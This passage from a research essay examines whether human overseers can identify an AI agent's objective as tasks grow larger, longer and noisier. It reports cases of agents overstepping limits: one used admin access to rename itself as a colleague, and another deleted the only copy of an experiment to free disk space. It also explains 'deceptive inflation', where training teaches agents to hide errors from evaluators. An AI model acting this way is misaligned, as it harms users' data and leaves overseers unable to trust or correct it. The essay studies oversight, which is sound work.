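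The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's choice. Another saw bars that split the agent's predicted future reward into types, such as damage to enemies and damage to allies. A third group saw both, and the fourth saw neither. Participants predicted the agent's actions throughout the task and then, at the end, described how the agent worked.

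Only the group that saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than the group that saw none. But those participants had a disproportionately high mental load, and in some situations they predicted the agent's next action worse than all three other groups. The reward bars give information about the agent's objective, but the experiment tested how well people described the agent in general and predicted its moves, not whether they could pick its goal from a list.

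*Experiential Explanations For Reinforcement Learning* describes a way to give people reward information that needs less interpretation. The method trains additional models to learn how each source of reward affects the agent in different states, then uses them to explain the agent's choices. For the delivery robot, an explanation might be that going straight ahead would take it through the water. The paper reports two studies in which participants who received these explanations predicted the agent's actions better than those who received other standard types. These studies again measured how well people predicted actions, not whether they knew the agent's goal.

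In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) worked with the video game Ms. Pacman, which has a much larger state space. They trained three agents with different rewards. The first received the game's standard rewards, which are highest for eating ghosts that have turned blue. The second earned points only for eating power pills, and the third earned one point for every step in which no ghost killed it. Each reward function takes a sentence to describe, but each agent has to choose actions on a vast number of different screens.

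The counterfactual explanations show the smallest change to a screen that would make the agent choose a different action. In one example, Pacman doesn't take the quickest route to a pill, but does when a ghost is removed from the screen. This suggests that the agent was avoiding the ghost rather than overlooking the route.

Participants who saw these explanations were better at identifying the agents' strategies than those who saw counterfactuals from an earlier method. The earlier method had helped people spot an agent that couldn't see a certain object in Space Invaders, but they only had to notice that the object never changed in the altered pictures. Recognising a strategy requires understanding how a change affects the agent's choice. The three Pacman agents had different reward functions, so asking people to identify their strategies comes closer to measuring knowledge of objectives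 than asking them to predict the next move.

Explanations don't always help this much. In the other Ms. Pacman study, by Towers, Du and colleagues, people who saw explanations of the agent's next action identified its goal at a rate close to chance. The two studies used different explanations and questions, so comparing their results can't show how much the size of the game contributed.

### Choosing which states to show

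When a task has too many states to show them all, researchers can make a policy summary, a small selection of states or short recordings that represent the agent's behaviour. One common approach is to choose states where the agent's decision makes a large difference to its expected reward:

importance(s) = (highest Q(s, a)) − (lowest Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is again the agent's expected total reward. On the square between the water and the desk, the delivery robot can earn 9 points by moving east to the desk. If it moves west into the water and then turns back, it earns 3. The difference, 6, is the importance of that square. In the north-west corner, both available moves lead to equally good routes, so the importance is 0 and a summary would probably leave that square out.

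Huang and colleagues tested a similar idea with a simulated self-driving car. As Anderson and colleagues describe it, the car's choices matter little on an empty road but a great deal in heavy traffic. Huang and colleagues found that showing people these critical states helped them place more trust in the better-trained of two agents. But the experiment measured trust, and a person can correctly trust one agent more than another without knowing the goal of either.

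Such a summary can leave out the states that an overseer most needs to see, because the importance score depends on the agent's own estimates of future reward. If the delivery robot's reward function has no feature for wet paint, a freshly painted square counts as ordinary dry floor, and the summary may leave out the robot driving across it. The selection can also be wrong if the estimates are wrong.

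Important states may also fail to distinguish between possible objectives, such as delivering and recharging when the charging point is next to the desk. A state where the two objectives lead to different moves would be more useful, but the person making the summary must have thought of both objectives to find it.

Showing the agent in situations outside its normal runs can help people recognise its behaviour, as it did in the grid-of-rooms experiment. It is less clear how much this helps them identify its goal.

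### Simple objectives and complicated behaviour

Michaud, Gleave and Russell expect objectives to stay fairly simple while policies become more complex. If they are right, a larger task need not make the agent's goal harder to understand. The delivery robot's three weights would be enough to describe its objective in a building with a million states. An overseer who knew those weights could work out what the robot should do in places where nobody had watched it.

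Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, found that people without expertise in AI can predict behaviour from a stated objective. The study used three small tasks: a robot moving a suitcase, a robot arm stacking blocks, and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. Each task had six or seven yes-or-no facts and four or five possible actions. Fifteen participants read either a goal (a list of facts to achieve) or a reward function (a table of scores) and chose which of three videos matched it. They chose correctly 93% of the time for goals and 91% for reward functions, compared with 33% for guessing.

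A second group of fifteen had the opposite task of watching a video and writing an objective that would produce the behaviour in it. They succeeded only 18% of the time when they wrote goals and 47% when they wrote reward functions. Their most common mistake with goals was to include something that was true only temporarily, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot had put the suitcase down by the end.

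The two percentages are not directly comparable with those for the first group, because writing an objective is harder than choosing between three videos. But participants did not have to find the agent's actual reward function, since any reward function that produced the behaviour in the video counted as correct. The tasks had at most 128 combinations of facts, and people still had trouble inferring a simple objective from behaviour.

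Part of the difficulty was noticing what had changed. Rani and colleagues added animations that showed which facts had become false, then repeated the test with five new participants. Success rose to 73% for goals and 67% for reward functions. These figures are rough because so few people took part, but the increase for goals is large. It suggests that showing the same behaviour more clearly can make the objective easier to infer, even when the number of states stays the same.

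The argument from simple objectives is therefore stronger for overseers who are told the objective than for those who have to infer it. It also depends on having few features, and larger tasks often introduce new considerations. A robot that leaves its office for the rest of the building may need penalties for blocking fire exits, holding up lifts and entering private rooms. If the designers add a feature for each of these, the robot's objective grows along with its environment, and Sanneman and Shah's results suggest that people will understand the objective less well.

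None of these experiments varied the number of states while keeping everything else the same. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* treats environment complexity as a separate dimension, but Sanneman's later experiments varied other things. Anderson and colleagues' game had 14 decision states and Ms. Pacman has far more, but the two experiments also differed in their agents, explanations and tests. Rani and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in larger state spaces.

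A direct test could place the delivery robot on floors of 25 and 2,500 squares, with the same reward function and the same list of possible goals. The robot would have to start equally far from the desk on both floors, or the larger floor would also make the task longer. Participants would watch the same number of moves and then identify the robot's goal. If the extra squares were all empty floor, then by the simple-objective argument, people should do about equally well on both floors. A second version could fill the extra squares with new combinations of obstacles and destinations, keeping the reward function and the list of goals fixed. If scores fell only in this version, that would mean that the variety of states, not their number alone, makes an objective harder to identify.

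## Longer tasks: from single moves to runs of many hours

A longer task gives an overseer more behaviour to learn from, which could only help an ideal observer. But people rarely read all of a long run. They look at a few moves, a summary or the final result, and the agent's objective may change in the parts they don't check.

### What a single move can reveal

An agent trained with a reward function picks moves that lead to a high total reward over the whole run, so the reason for a move may lie hundreds of steps ahead. When the delivery robot turns north at a junction, it may be avoiding water, heading for a lift or fetching another parcel, and the turn looks the same in each case.

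A single move can also carry only so much information. The robot has four possible moves, so one move can sort its possible goals into at most four groups. Four moves allow only 256 sequences, too few to distinguish the 400 goals of a robot that can take any of 20 objects to any of 20 rooms. Even if the robot never errs, an ideal observer needs at least five moves to be certain of its goal.

Most moves distinguish between goals much less well than the steps in the corridor example, and two goals may call for the same actions until late in the task. Suppose only one move in twenty helps to distinguish the desk from the charging point, and each of those moves is as informative as a corridor step. The observer, who needed 6.7 steps on average to be 99% sure in the corridor, would now need about 134. An overseer who saw one random move would have a 95% chance of learning nothing about which goal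 the robot had.

### Identifying goals in Ms. Pacman

In their goal-identification test on Ms. Pacman, Towers and colleagues compared explanations of an agent's next move with explanations that look further ahead. Of the four agents they used, "eat dots" earned a point for every dot, and "pills and ghosts" earned a point for every energy pill and blue ghost it ate. "Survive" earned half a point for each time step it stayed alive, while "lose a life" lost half a point for each step, so its best strategy was to die quickly.

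The researchers took 20 screens from the game and generated explanations of what each agent would do there. They recruited 100 people online, who each answered four questions about each type of explanation. Random guessing would give the right answer 25% of the time. After each set of questions, participants rated how well they had understood the explanation.

| What participants saw | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
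|---|---|---|
| A video of what the agent did after a similar screen in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| A chart and text giving the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 time steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| A sentence describing the agent's next move | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| A saliency map of what most influenced the next move | 22.5% | 3.23 |

With 400 answers for each explanation, guessing would usually score between about 21% and 29%, so neither next-move explanation clearly beat chance.

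The expected-reward explanation beat chance, but mainly for one goal. Participants identified the "lose a life" agent 50.5% of the time, probably because it was the only one that expected negative rewards. For the other three goals, accuracy averaged about 30%. Participants had to work out which goal would produce rewards of that size and frequency, and most could not.

Even with the video, people confused goals that overlapped. For the "eat dots" agent, 46 of 100 answers were "pills and ghosts" and only 41 were correct. An agent on its way to a pill eats the dots in its path, so a short clip can fit both goals. For the "lose a life" agent, 45 answers were correct, 28 were "pills and ghosts" and 21 were "survive".

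People also brought their own expectations about agents' goals. When they read only the next move, they chose "survive" in 36% of answers, although it was correct in 25%. Choosing it so often probably explains much of their 46.5% accuracy for that goal. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four agents. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people consider important for a goal differ from those that influence a neural network.

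Participants were often confident when they were wrong. They marked 220 of their 400 answers about the next-move sentence as "confident" or "very confident", and about 28% of those were correct. Confidence predicted accuracy better for the video, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. Participants rated their understanding of the video and the next-move sentence almost equally, even though they identified nearly twice as many goals with the video.

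The study measured knowledge of the agent's goal directly, which few others do, and found that people learn little about a goal from an explanation of one move. But the explanations differed in form as well as in how far ahead they went, and a video may be easier to follow than a chart. Towers and colleagues also kept the task the same length, so their results don't show how quickly understanding declines as a task gets longer.

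### How to measure the length of a run

Agents built on language models work by writing text and using tools such as a web browser or a command line. They leave a record that people can read and whose length they can measure in several ways.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code, copy it and start a server. It had administrator access to the company chat and used it to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run took 22 minutes and 98 actions, but only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent.

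The number of steps, 98 here, is easy to count but can mislead. One step may be a single keystroke or a program that runs for an hour. Wang and colleagues note that failed attempts can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a record may be long because the agent struggled rather than because the task was demanding.

Tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, better measure how much there is to read. Wang and colleagues report that runs in a simulated vending-machine business exceed 20 million tokens, even though each decision is simple. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 1,000 hours to read that much text.

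Clock time is how long the agent works, or waits, before someone checks on it. Human-equivalent time is how long a skilled person would need for the same task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses human-equivalent time to measure what models can do. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only about one turn in a thousand in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, ran longer than about 42 minutes. A turn ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

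Human-equivalent time has since grown. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a METR result of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026. That was close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that these figures don't measure how long an agent can safely work alone. The test tasks are relatively tidy, and many users need a success rate well above 50%.

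An overseer who is mainly worried about harm might count only the actions with outside effects. Someone who read ten random actions from the Alex Turner run would have about a one-in-five chance of seeing either of the two that mattered. A list of outside effects would contain only those two. But the overseer still has to recognise a harmful entry. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building software and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks. The software worked, so the benchmark counted the run as a success.

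### What people learn from a long record

Two recent studies tested whether a better display helps people follow long runs. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly and accurately eight people could find information in the record of a run. The agents had either trained an image classifier or repeatedly improved a prompt for answering medical questions. Each participant examined one run in AgentGUI and another in a standard dashboard containing the same categories of information. AgentGUI separates the agent's reasoning, tool use and files and shows how long the agent spent on each activity.

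Participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the dashboard. At 14 or 15 questions per run, that is about 22 minutes instead of 35. Accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, though the dashboard average would have been about 84% without one participant who scored 50%.

The questions covered what the agent did, how long it took, which files it produced and what went wrong. Participants also received hints about where to look. The experiment therefore tested how well people could find facts in a record. Someone could answer every question correctly without knowing why the agent did what it did.

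In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to asking about objectives, but they relied on people's own ratings. They first interviewed 12 researchers and engineers whose agents ran for between a few minutes and more than 19 hours. All 12 had trouble working out what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. Another had confirmed that the agent followed the plan, then found a programming error that affected the result.

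Suh and colleagues then built Atlas, which shows a run as a tree, with the research goal at the root and branches for the directions the agent pursued, postponed or rejected. They tested it with 14 researchers, who each supplied two research questions for agents to investigate. Participants reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in a standard chat window with a file viewer, and had 20 minutes for each.

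Participants rated their understanding of the agent's decisions at a median of 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with the standard display. The standard display also listed the rejected and postponed options, but participants had trouble finding them in the long text. Their ratings of how well they could connect the work to the research goal improved less, and five participants gave both displays the same score. In a later trial, one participant had concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had succeeded, but the tree showed that the agent had never obtained the intended data.

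Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings don't show whether people became better at checking the agent's work. This limitation matters because participants in the Ms. Pacman study gave almost equal ratings to two explanations with very different accuracy. A larger sample would make the Atlas ratings more precise, but it wouldn't show whether participants were right about the agent's decisions. AgentGUI did score answers, but with only eight participants its estimates are rough.

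Neither study compared people's performance on short and long runs, and the Ms. Pacman study didn't vary length either. In a controlled test, researchers would plant the same error in runs of different lengths and measure how often people found it.

Rahman and colleagues did find that AI judges became less accurate as runs got longer. Human annotators marked the first mistake in software-engineering and computer-use runs, which averaged about 30 steps and had as many as 200. Six leading AI models then tried to find the same mistakes. The best model found 27% of them in software-engineering runs and 32% in computer-use runs.

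People did considerably better, at least with a purpose-built display and a clear definition of a mistake. Two annotators working independently agreed well on which step contained the first mistake, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect). They were looking for errors in the work, so this result doesn't show whether people can identify the agent's goal.

An error can occur long before it has any visible effect. Wang and colleagues used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically came 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap between the error and its visible result was 67% of the run. In a 100-step run, the error would come at about step 18 and the visible failure at about step 85. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, but the agents usually did not act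 on it. An overseer who reads only the last few steps will probably miss both the error and the evidence. Wang and colleagues left out seven records of more than 200,000 characters because, in their view, neither a person nor a model could read them in one pass.

### Reading time

The runs in the Atlas study lasted 84 minutes on average and produced 170 items, such as papers, hypotheses, experiments and reports. A 20-minute review would leave seven seconds for each item. At two minutes per item, a review would take 5 hours and 40 minutes, four times as long as the run. Many of the items were published papers that a researcher could skip, but the overseer still has to decide which ones matter. Before the study, 13 of the 14 participants said they usually skimmed an agent's output and concentrated on what looked important, and two said they read it from beginning to end.

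The same calculation can be made for a whole working day:

share reviewed = review time available ÷ (hours of agent work × review time needed per hour)

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That is almost 25 hours of agent work per person per eight-hour day. If each hour of agent work needed half an hour of review, reviewing all of it would take over 12 hours a day. Someone with two hours a day for review could cover 16% of the work, or 8% if the amount of agent work doubled.

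Half an hour of review per hour of agent work is an assumption, but it matches someone who spends two hours reviewing a four-hour run, which is within the range that Suh and colleagues' interviewees reported. Agents also spend some of their time waiting for programs to finish, and that time produces little to read.

Data on code review suggest that reviewers have not kept up with the growing volume of code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied open-source AI projects between early 2024 and mid-2026. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code at the end of the period than at the start. Meanwhile, the number of human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of its original level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. These figures imply that reviewers wrote only slightly more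 comments on nearly three times as much code. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with overall averages. Comments are also an imperfect sign of attention, since a reviewer may understand a change and have nothing to add.

Asking people to approve more actions could make oversight worse if it tires them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates reviewers who become less reliable after a fixed number of approvals. Dangerous actions got through more often when reviewers were sent every action than when they were sent about two-thirds of them. Turan assumed the rate at which reviewers tire, so the simulation doesn't show how large the effect is in practice.

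### When people step in

Anthropic has reported how long agents work in real use before someone intervenes, though in minutes and turns rather than steps. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

As users gained experience, they checked fewer actions in advance but interrupted more often. New users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. New users interrupted about one turn in 20, and experienced users about one in 11. Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy, with experienced users watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

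That may be right, but a user can interrupt an agent without knowing its objective. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical information or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the corrections may have come from users who realised the agent was pursuing the wrong objective, but the categories don't separate those from other corrections.

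Users may learn more about how the agent has understood the task from the questions it asks. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches. If a user wants a quick repair and the agent offers three ways to redesign the program, the user learns about the misunderstanding before the work begins. But this works only if the agent recognises that there is a choice to make, and Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

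People still steer many of the longer tasks. OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in over half of its researchers' successful tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours. This measures how often people helped an agent succeed, but doesn't show whether they knew what it was pursuing between interventions.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose that AI companies regularly test whether their staff understand the work agents do for them. An independent auditor would choose a piece of research or a change to a system, study it, and question the staff responsible at short notice in a meeting of up to about 90 minutes. The staff would have to explain how the work was designed, how the software behaves, why they made changes and what they found, without using AI to analyse the work or produce answers. If they failed, the company would pause any release that depended on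 the work until they could show they understood it.

Auditors would check a sample of the work, because they couldn't check all of it. If a proportion p of all projects would fail an audit, the probability that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. With a rate of 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. These audits are good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding but poor at finding one particular problem. If a company completed 400 projects and only one contained a serious error that nobody understood, 17 random audits would have about a 4% chance of selecting it. Auditors could improve the odds by looking for warning signs, such as large changes that received little review.

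The audits would also take a lot of work. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or 45 hours per audit, plus about 150 hours from the company's staff. The proposal is still untested, and the pilot would have to test whether different auditors give the same grades.

Passing an audit would show that people understood the work, but not necessarily the objective of the agent that did it. The proposed standard does not require staff to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because researchers can't yet do so. A team could correctly explain every part of a program without knowing whether the agent had been trying to solve the problem or to pass the tests.

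### When the objective changes during a run

Goal drift is a change in an agent's objective during a run. An overseer may identify the objective correctly at the start and be wrong an hour later. If the objective has a fixed probability h of changing at each step, and never changes back, the overseer's original answer is still correct after n steps with probability

(1 − h)ⁿ

If h is one in a thousand, that probability is 90% after 100 steps, 37% after 1,000, and less than 1% after 5,000. To keep the chance of an unnoticed change below about 5%, the overseer would have to identify the objective again every 50 steps, or about 100 times in a run of 5,000. A real agent's objective may be more likely to change at some points than others, for example after a setback or when new instructions arrive. But the calculation shows why someone who studies the beginning of a run carefully and skims the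 rest could be confident in an outdated answer.

Sometimes the user changes the objective deliberately. In Anthropic's data, 5% of interruptions were to change the task's requirements. In those cases, an agent that kept pursuing its original goal would be the problem.

Recent studies have measured how agents go off course, but it is hard to tell from their results whether the agents' objectives changed. Zhu and Cai cite evidence that groups of AI models debating a problem can move away from the original question as the discussion gets longer. Rahman and colleagues found that a step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. After their first mistake, agents completed the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the error. An agent that had adopted a new objective would produce a string of wrong steps like this, but so would one still pursuing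 the original objective while acting on a false belief.

Zhao and colleagues tested an AgentGUI feature meant to prevent drift. Small language models had to extract information from 98 files in an invented patient's medical records and produce 15 documents. If any documents were missing, a larger model compared the work with the instructions and told the agent what to correct. After one check, the completion rate rose for all four model sizes. The largest increase was from 44% to 78%, but the researchers think this model did badly at first because it used a form of file address that the system rejected, and correcting a file address doesn't change the agent's objective.

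The Alex Turner run is ambiguous in the same way. The agent may have wanted the code throughout and believed Alex had received its question, or its objective may have changed from getting the code to waiting for a reply. Both explanations fit the 81 turns of waiting. An overseer could test them by telling the agent that Alex never received the message. If the agent still wanted the code, it should contact him, but if its objective had become waiting, it might keep waiting. Long reasoning can also become incoherent, in which case the agent's response might fit neither explanation.

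## Chance and hidden information

An agent can do something odd without having changed its objective. Suppose the delivery robot is heading east along the corridor to the recipient's desk, and then moves one square west. The floor may be slippery, and the robot slid back while trying to go east. The robot may choose its moves partly at random, as language models usually do when they pick each word, and this time it picked a bad one. Or it may have turned back for a good reason, such as a trolley that the overseer's camera didn't show.

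These cases look the same on camera, but each would take different information to identify. A log of the wheel commands would show whether the robot tried to go east. Running the robot again from the same square would show whether it usually makes that move, and a second camera would show the trolley. Without any of this information, an overseer may conclude that the robot's goal is to reach the charging point at the west end.

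### How noise slows an observer down

In the earlier corridor calculation, the robot went the right way 80% of the time, and each step gave an ideal observer 0.83 nats of evidence on average. Now suppose the floor reverses one move in three. A robot heading for the desk moves east with probability 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6, and a robot heading for the charging point does so with probability 0.4. An eastward step now provides ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.41 nats in favour of the desk, and the average is

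0.6 × 0.41 − 0.4 × 0.41 = 0.08 nats

Each step now provides about a tenth as much evidence as before. To be 99% sure, the observer needs to see twelve more eastward steps than westward ones, and the lead grows by an average of only 0.2 per step. That takes 60 steps on average, compared with 6.7 before. The evidence per step is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between the two probabilities, so a little more noise can greatly increase the number of steps needed. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the observer needs about 230 steps.

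A robot on a dry floor would produce the same probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 if its rationality parameter fell from 0.69 to 0.2. A camera that captured only one random move in ten would also cut the evidence to about 0.08 nats per step. But an observer who can read the wheel commands loses no evidence when the floor is slippery, because the robot's choices are still just as informative. A complete log would supply the moves that the camera missed. If the robot itself chooses erratically, the observer can only watch for longer.

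All these figures assume the observer knows about the noise. Someone who thinks the slippery floor is dry will treat every slide as a choice and still count each eastward step as 1.39 nats of evidence. If they decide once either direction is four steps ahead, they will put their chance of being wrong at about 1 in 250, when it is actually about 1 in 6.

Watching for longer would correct that mistake, because the robot still moves mostly in the right direction, but it wouldn't help if the noise favoured one direction. Suppose the corridor slopes, and the slope turns half of all eastward moves into westward ones. A robot heading for the desk now moves east 40% of the time, and one heading for the charging point 10% of the time. If the robot is heading for the desk, an observer who knows about the slope gains an average of 0.31 nats per step in favour of the desk. An observer who doesn't know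 about it gains an average of 0.28 nats per step in favour of the charging point, and so becomes more confident in the wrong answer the longer they watch.

### Judging decisions by their results

People who know how a decision turned out find it hard to separate the quality of the decision from luck. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The students gave the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the risk was the same both times. Seven of the eight students the researchers questioned afterwards said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but those seven showed the bias too.

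A bad result can be fair evidence of a bad decision if the decision-maker knew things that the judge doesn't. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, and told participants that they knew everything relevant that the gambler knew. One man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. Participants rated his choice, on a scale from −30 to 30, at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200 instead, they rated his choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

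Studies with much larger samples have found the same basic effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, showed each of 692 people one version of the heart operation. Their average rating of the physician's decision was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Only 44 participants said that outcomes shouldn't count, and even their ratings averaged 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports similar results from a panel of over 2,000 people, in two separate waves. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not reproduce a related effect, that luck changes how ethical people think a decision was.

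Overseers usually know less about a run than the agent does, so they have good reason to pay some attention to results. Suppose a careful robot breaks a parcel in 2% of runs and a careless one in 10%, and the overseer initially thinks the robot is equally likely to be either. After one broken parcel, the overseer should be 83% sure that the robot is careless. If the first parcel is intact instead, the figure should fall only from 50% to 48%, and it takes 19 intact parcels to offset one breakage. But if the log shows that the robot took every precaution, the breakage was bad luck and should not count against it. Outcome bias would lead the overseer to rate the robot lower anyway, and to give a careless robot credit for its lucky runs.

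It is unclear whether people judge machines in quite this way. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023), users who got better results rated the same agent as more able, benevolent and honest, even though the difference came from the users' own behaviour. Benevolence concerns what the agent is trying to do, so this comes closer to a mistake about its objective. But *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) found an effect in the opposite direction. Participants blamed an AI less, and thought it had known less, when it caused harm than when it got lucky and caused none. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025), 900 people saw identical records of success attributed to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A better record raised expectations most when people thought it belonged to a human.

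Luck can also change what an agent does next. Some language-model agents write themselves lessons after each run, and an unlucky failure may lead one to advise against a sound method. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) tested this in 256 invented tasks, each with a more reliable tool and a less reliable one. Adding three sentences about decision quality to the instructions for writing lessons reduced the rate at which models chose the worse tool after a chance failure to 7.5%. An overseer who sees an agent switch to a worse tool because of one unlucky run might wrongly suspect that its objective has changed.

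### Agents that are still learning

Agents that learn by trial and error behave erratically at first. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) asked nine people to think aloud while watching videos of an agent learning to cross a frozen lake. Of the participants' 264 statements, 23 were about the agent's goals. In one of these, a participant said the agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward function did not include safety.

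In a second study, 34 people watched videos of a cleaning robot learning to get around a room full of vases and a robot arm learning to push a box of medication across a table. The videos showed each robot early, midway and late in its training. Many of the goals participants described were correct, such as finding the dirt or moving the box to the target. But they also thought the robots were trying to map the room or find out how far the arm could reach, which neither reward function rewarded. Such answers had almost disappeared by the last videos, when the robots' behaviour had settled. Other participants thought the early movements were random, or doubted that the robot had any goal.

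Hilpert and colleagues told these 34 people the robots' objectives and rewards beforehand. After every video, they asked what goals the robot had, which encourages people to come up with some. The researchers didn't mark the answers as right or wrong. The study gives a good idea of the goals people think of when they watch erratic behaviour, but it can't show how often they are mistaken.

Very little research with people isolates the effect of chance. Hilpert's robots became more successful as they became less erratic, so the effects of success and erratic behavior can't be separated. The outcome-bias experiments vary luck, but participants mostly judge whether a decision was good, not what it was meant to achieve. None of these studies varied only the amount of chance and then had people identify an agent's goal. The corridor would make a simple test, with some participants watching the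 robot on a dry floor, some on a floor they knew was slippery, and some on a slippery floor they believed was dry.

### When overseers see only part of a run

Missing information can mislead an observer even when nobody is hiding anything. *Bayesian Inference of Self-intention Attributed by Observer* (Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues, 2018) simulates an agent moving around a field with two apples and two pears, watched by an observer who can see only the middle. In one run, an agent whose policy was to go to pears moved towards the apples, then turned and left the observer's view. The model of the observer at first gave apples a higher probability than pears of being the agent's goal.

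Hidden information becomes a bigger problem when people's judgements determine what the agent learns. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, evaluators compare pairs of runs and choose the better one. An algorithm learns a reward function from their choices, and the agent learns to score highly on it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens if the evaluators see only part of each run. An evaluator who sees observations o has to guess what happened, and values the run at

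the sum, over every run s that might have happened, of B(s | o) × G(s)

where B(s | o) is how likely the evaluator thinks run s is, and G(s) is its true total reward. Training then favours the policy whose runs look best to the evaluator.

In their simplest example, an agent installs software and can hide any error messages. Suppose a working installation is worth 6 points, a failure the user sees −3, a hidden failure −9, and leaving the computer alone 0. The installation works half the time. An agent that lets errors show averages 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 points, and one that hides them averages 3 − 4.5 = −1.5.

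An evaluator who finds nothing in the log about the installation can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If they think there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, they value the empty log at −0.9 points, and the agent that hides errors appears to earn 3 − 0.45 = 2.55 points, so it learns to hide them. If they thought the chance was more than one in three, letting errors show would look better. Lang and colleagues call the hiding "deceptive inflation", meaning that the agent does better in training because the evaluator overestimates it more.

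Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another example, a successful installation normally produces no message, but the agent can produce a detailed log that the user would rather not read. If the evaluator suspects that silence means the agent skipped the work, the agent learns to produce the log. This is "overjustification", or correcting the evaluator's underestimate by taking effort away from the work itself. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

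They proved that, in one broad class of cases, deceptive inflation and overjustification are the only ways such training can go wrong. The proof assumes that what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, with no added chance. If the policies that look best then differ from those that are best, any policy that looks best must show one or both of these failures. This can apply even to events outside the agent's control. In one of their mathematical examples, the agent learns to hide bad luck and to accept a worse result in order to reveal good luck. Gaps like these bias the record in the agent's favour, and more of the same record won't correct the bias, whereas a camera that misses moves at random only slows an observer down.

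A training method that accounts for what evaluators can't see can sometimes avoid the problem. In simulations, such a method found the best action in three of four cases where the ordinary method failed. In the fourth, the evaluator's choices didn't contain enough information, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was suppressing errors. Comparing runs therefore can't show how much the evaluator minds the suppression.

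These experiments used simulated evaluators and had them choose the better run, not name the agent's objective. The result still matters for understanding objectives, because an overseer who reads a clean log may conclude that the agent is trying to install software when training has rewarded it for producing clean logs.

### When failures are mostly random

An overseer who asks what a failing agent was trying to do assumes that it was trying to do something. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how consistent language models' failures are by running the same tasks many times and splitting the error into two parts:

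error = bias² + variance

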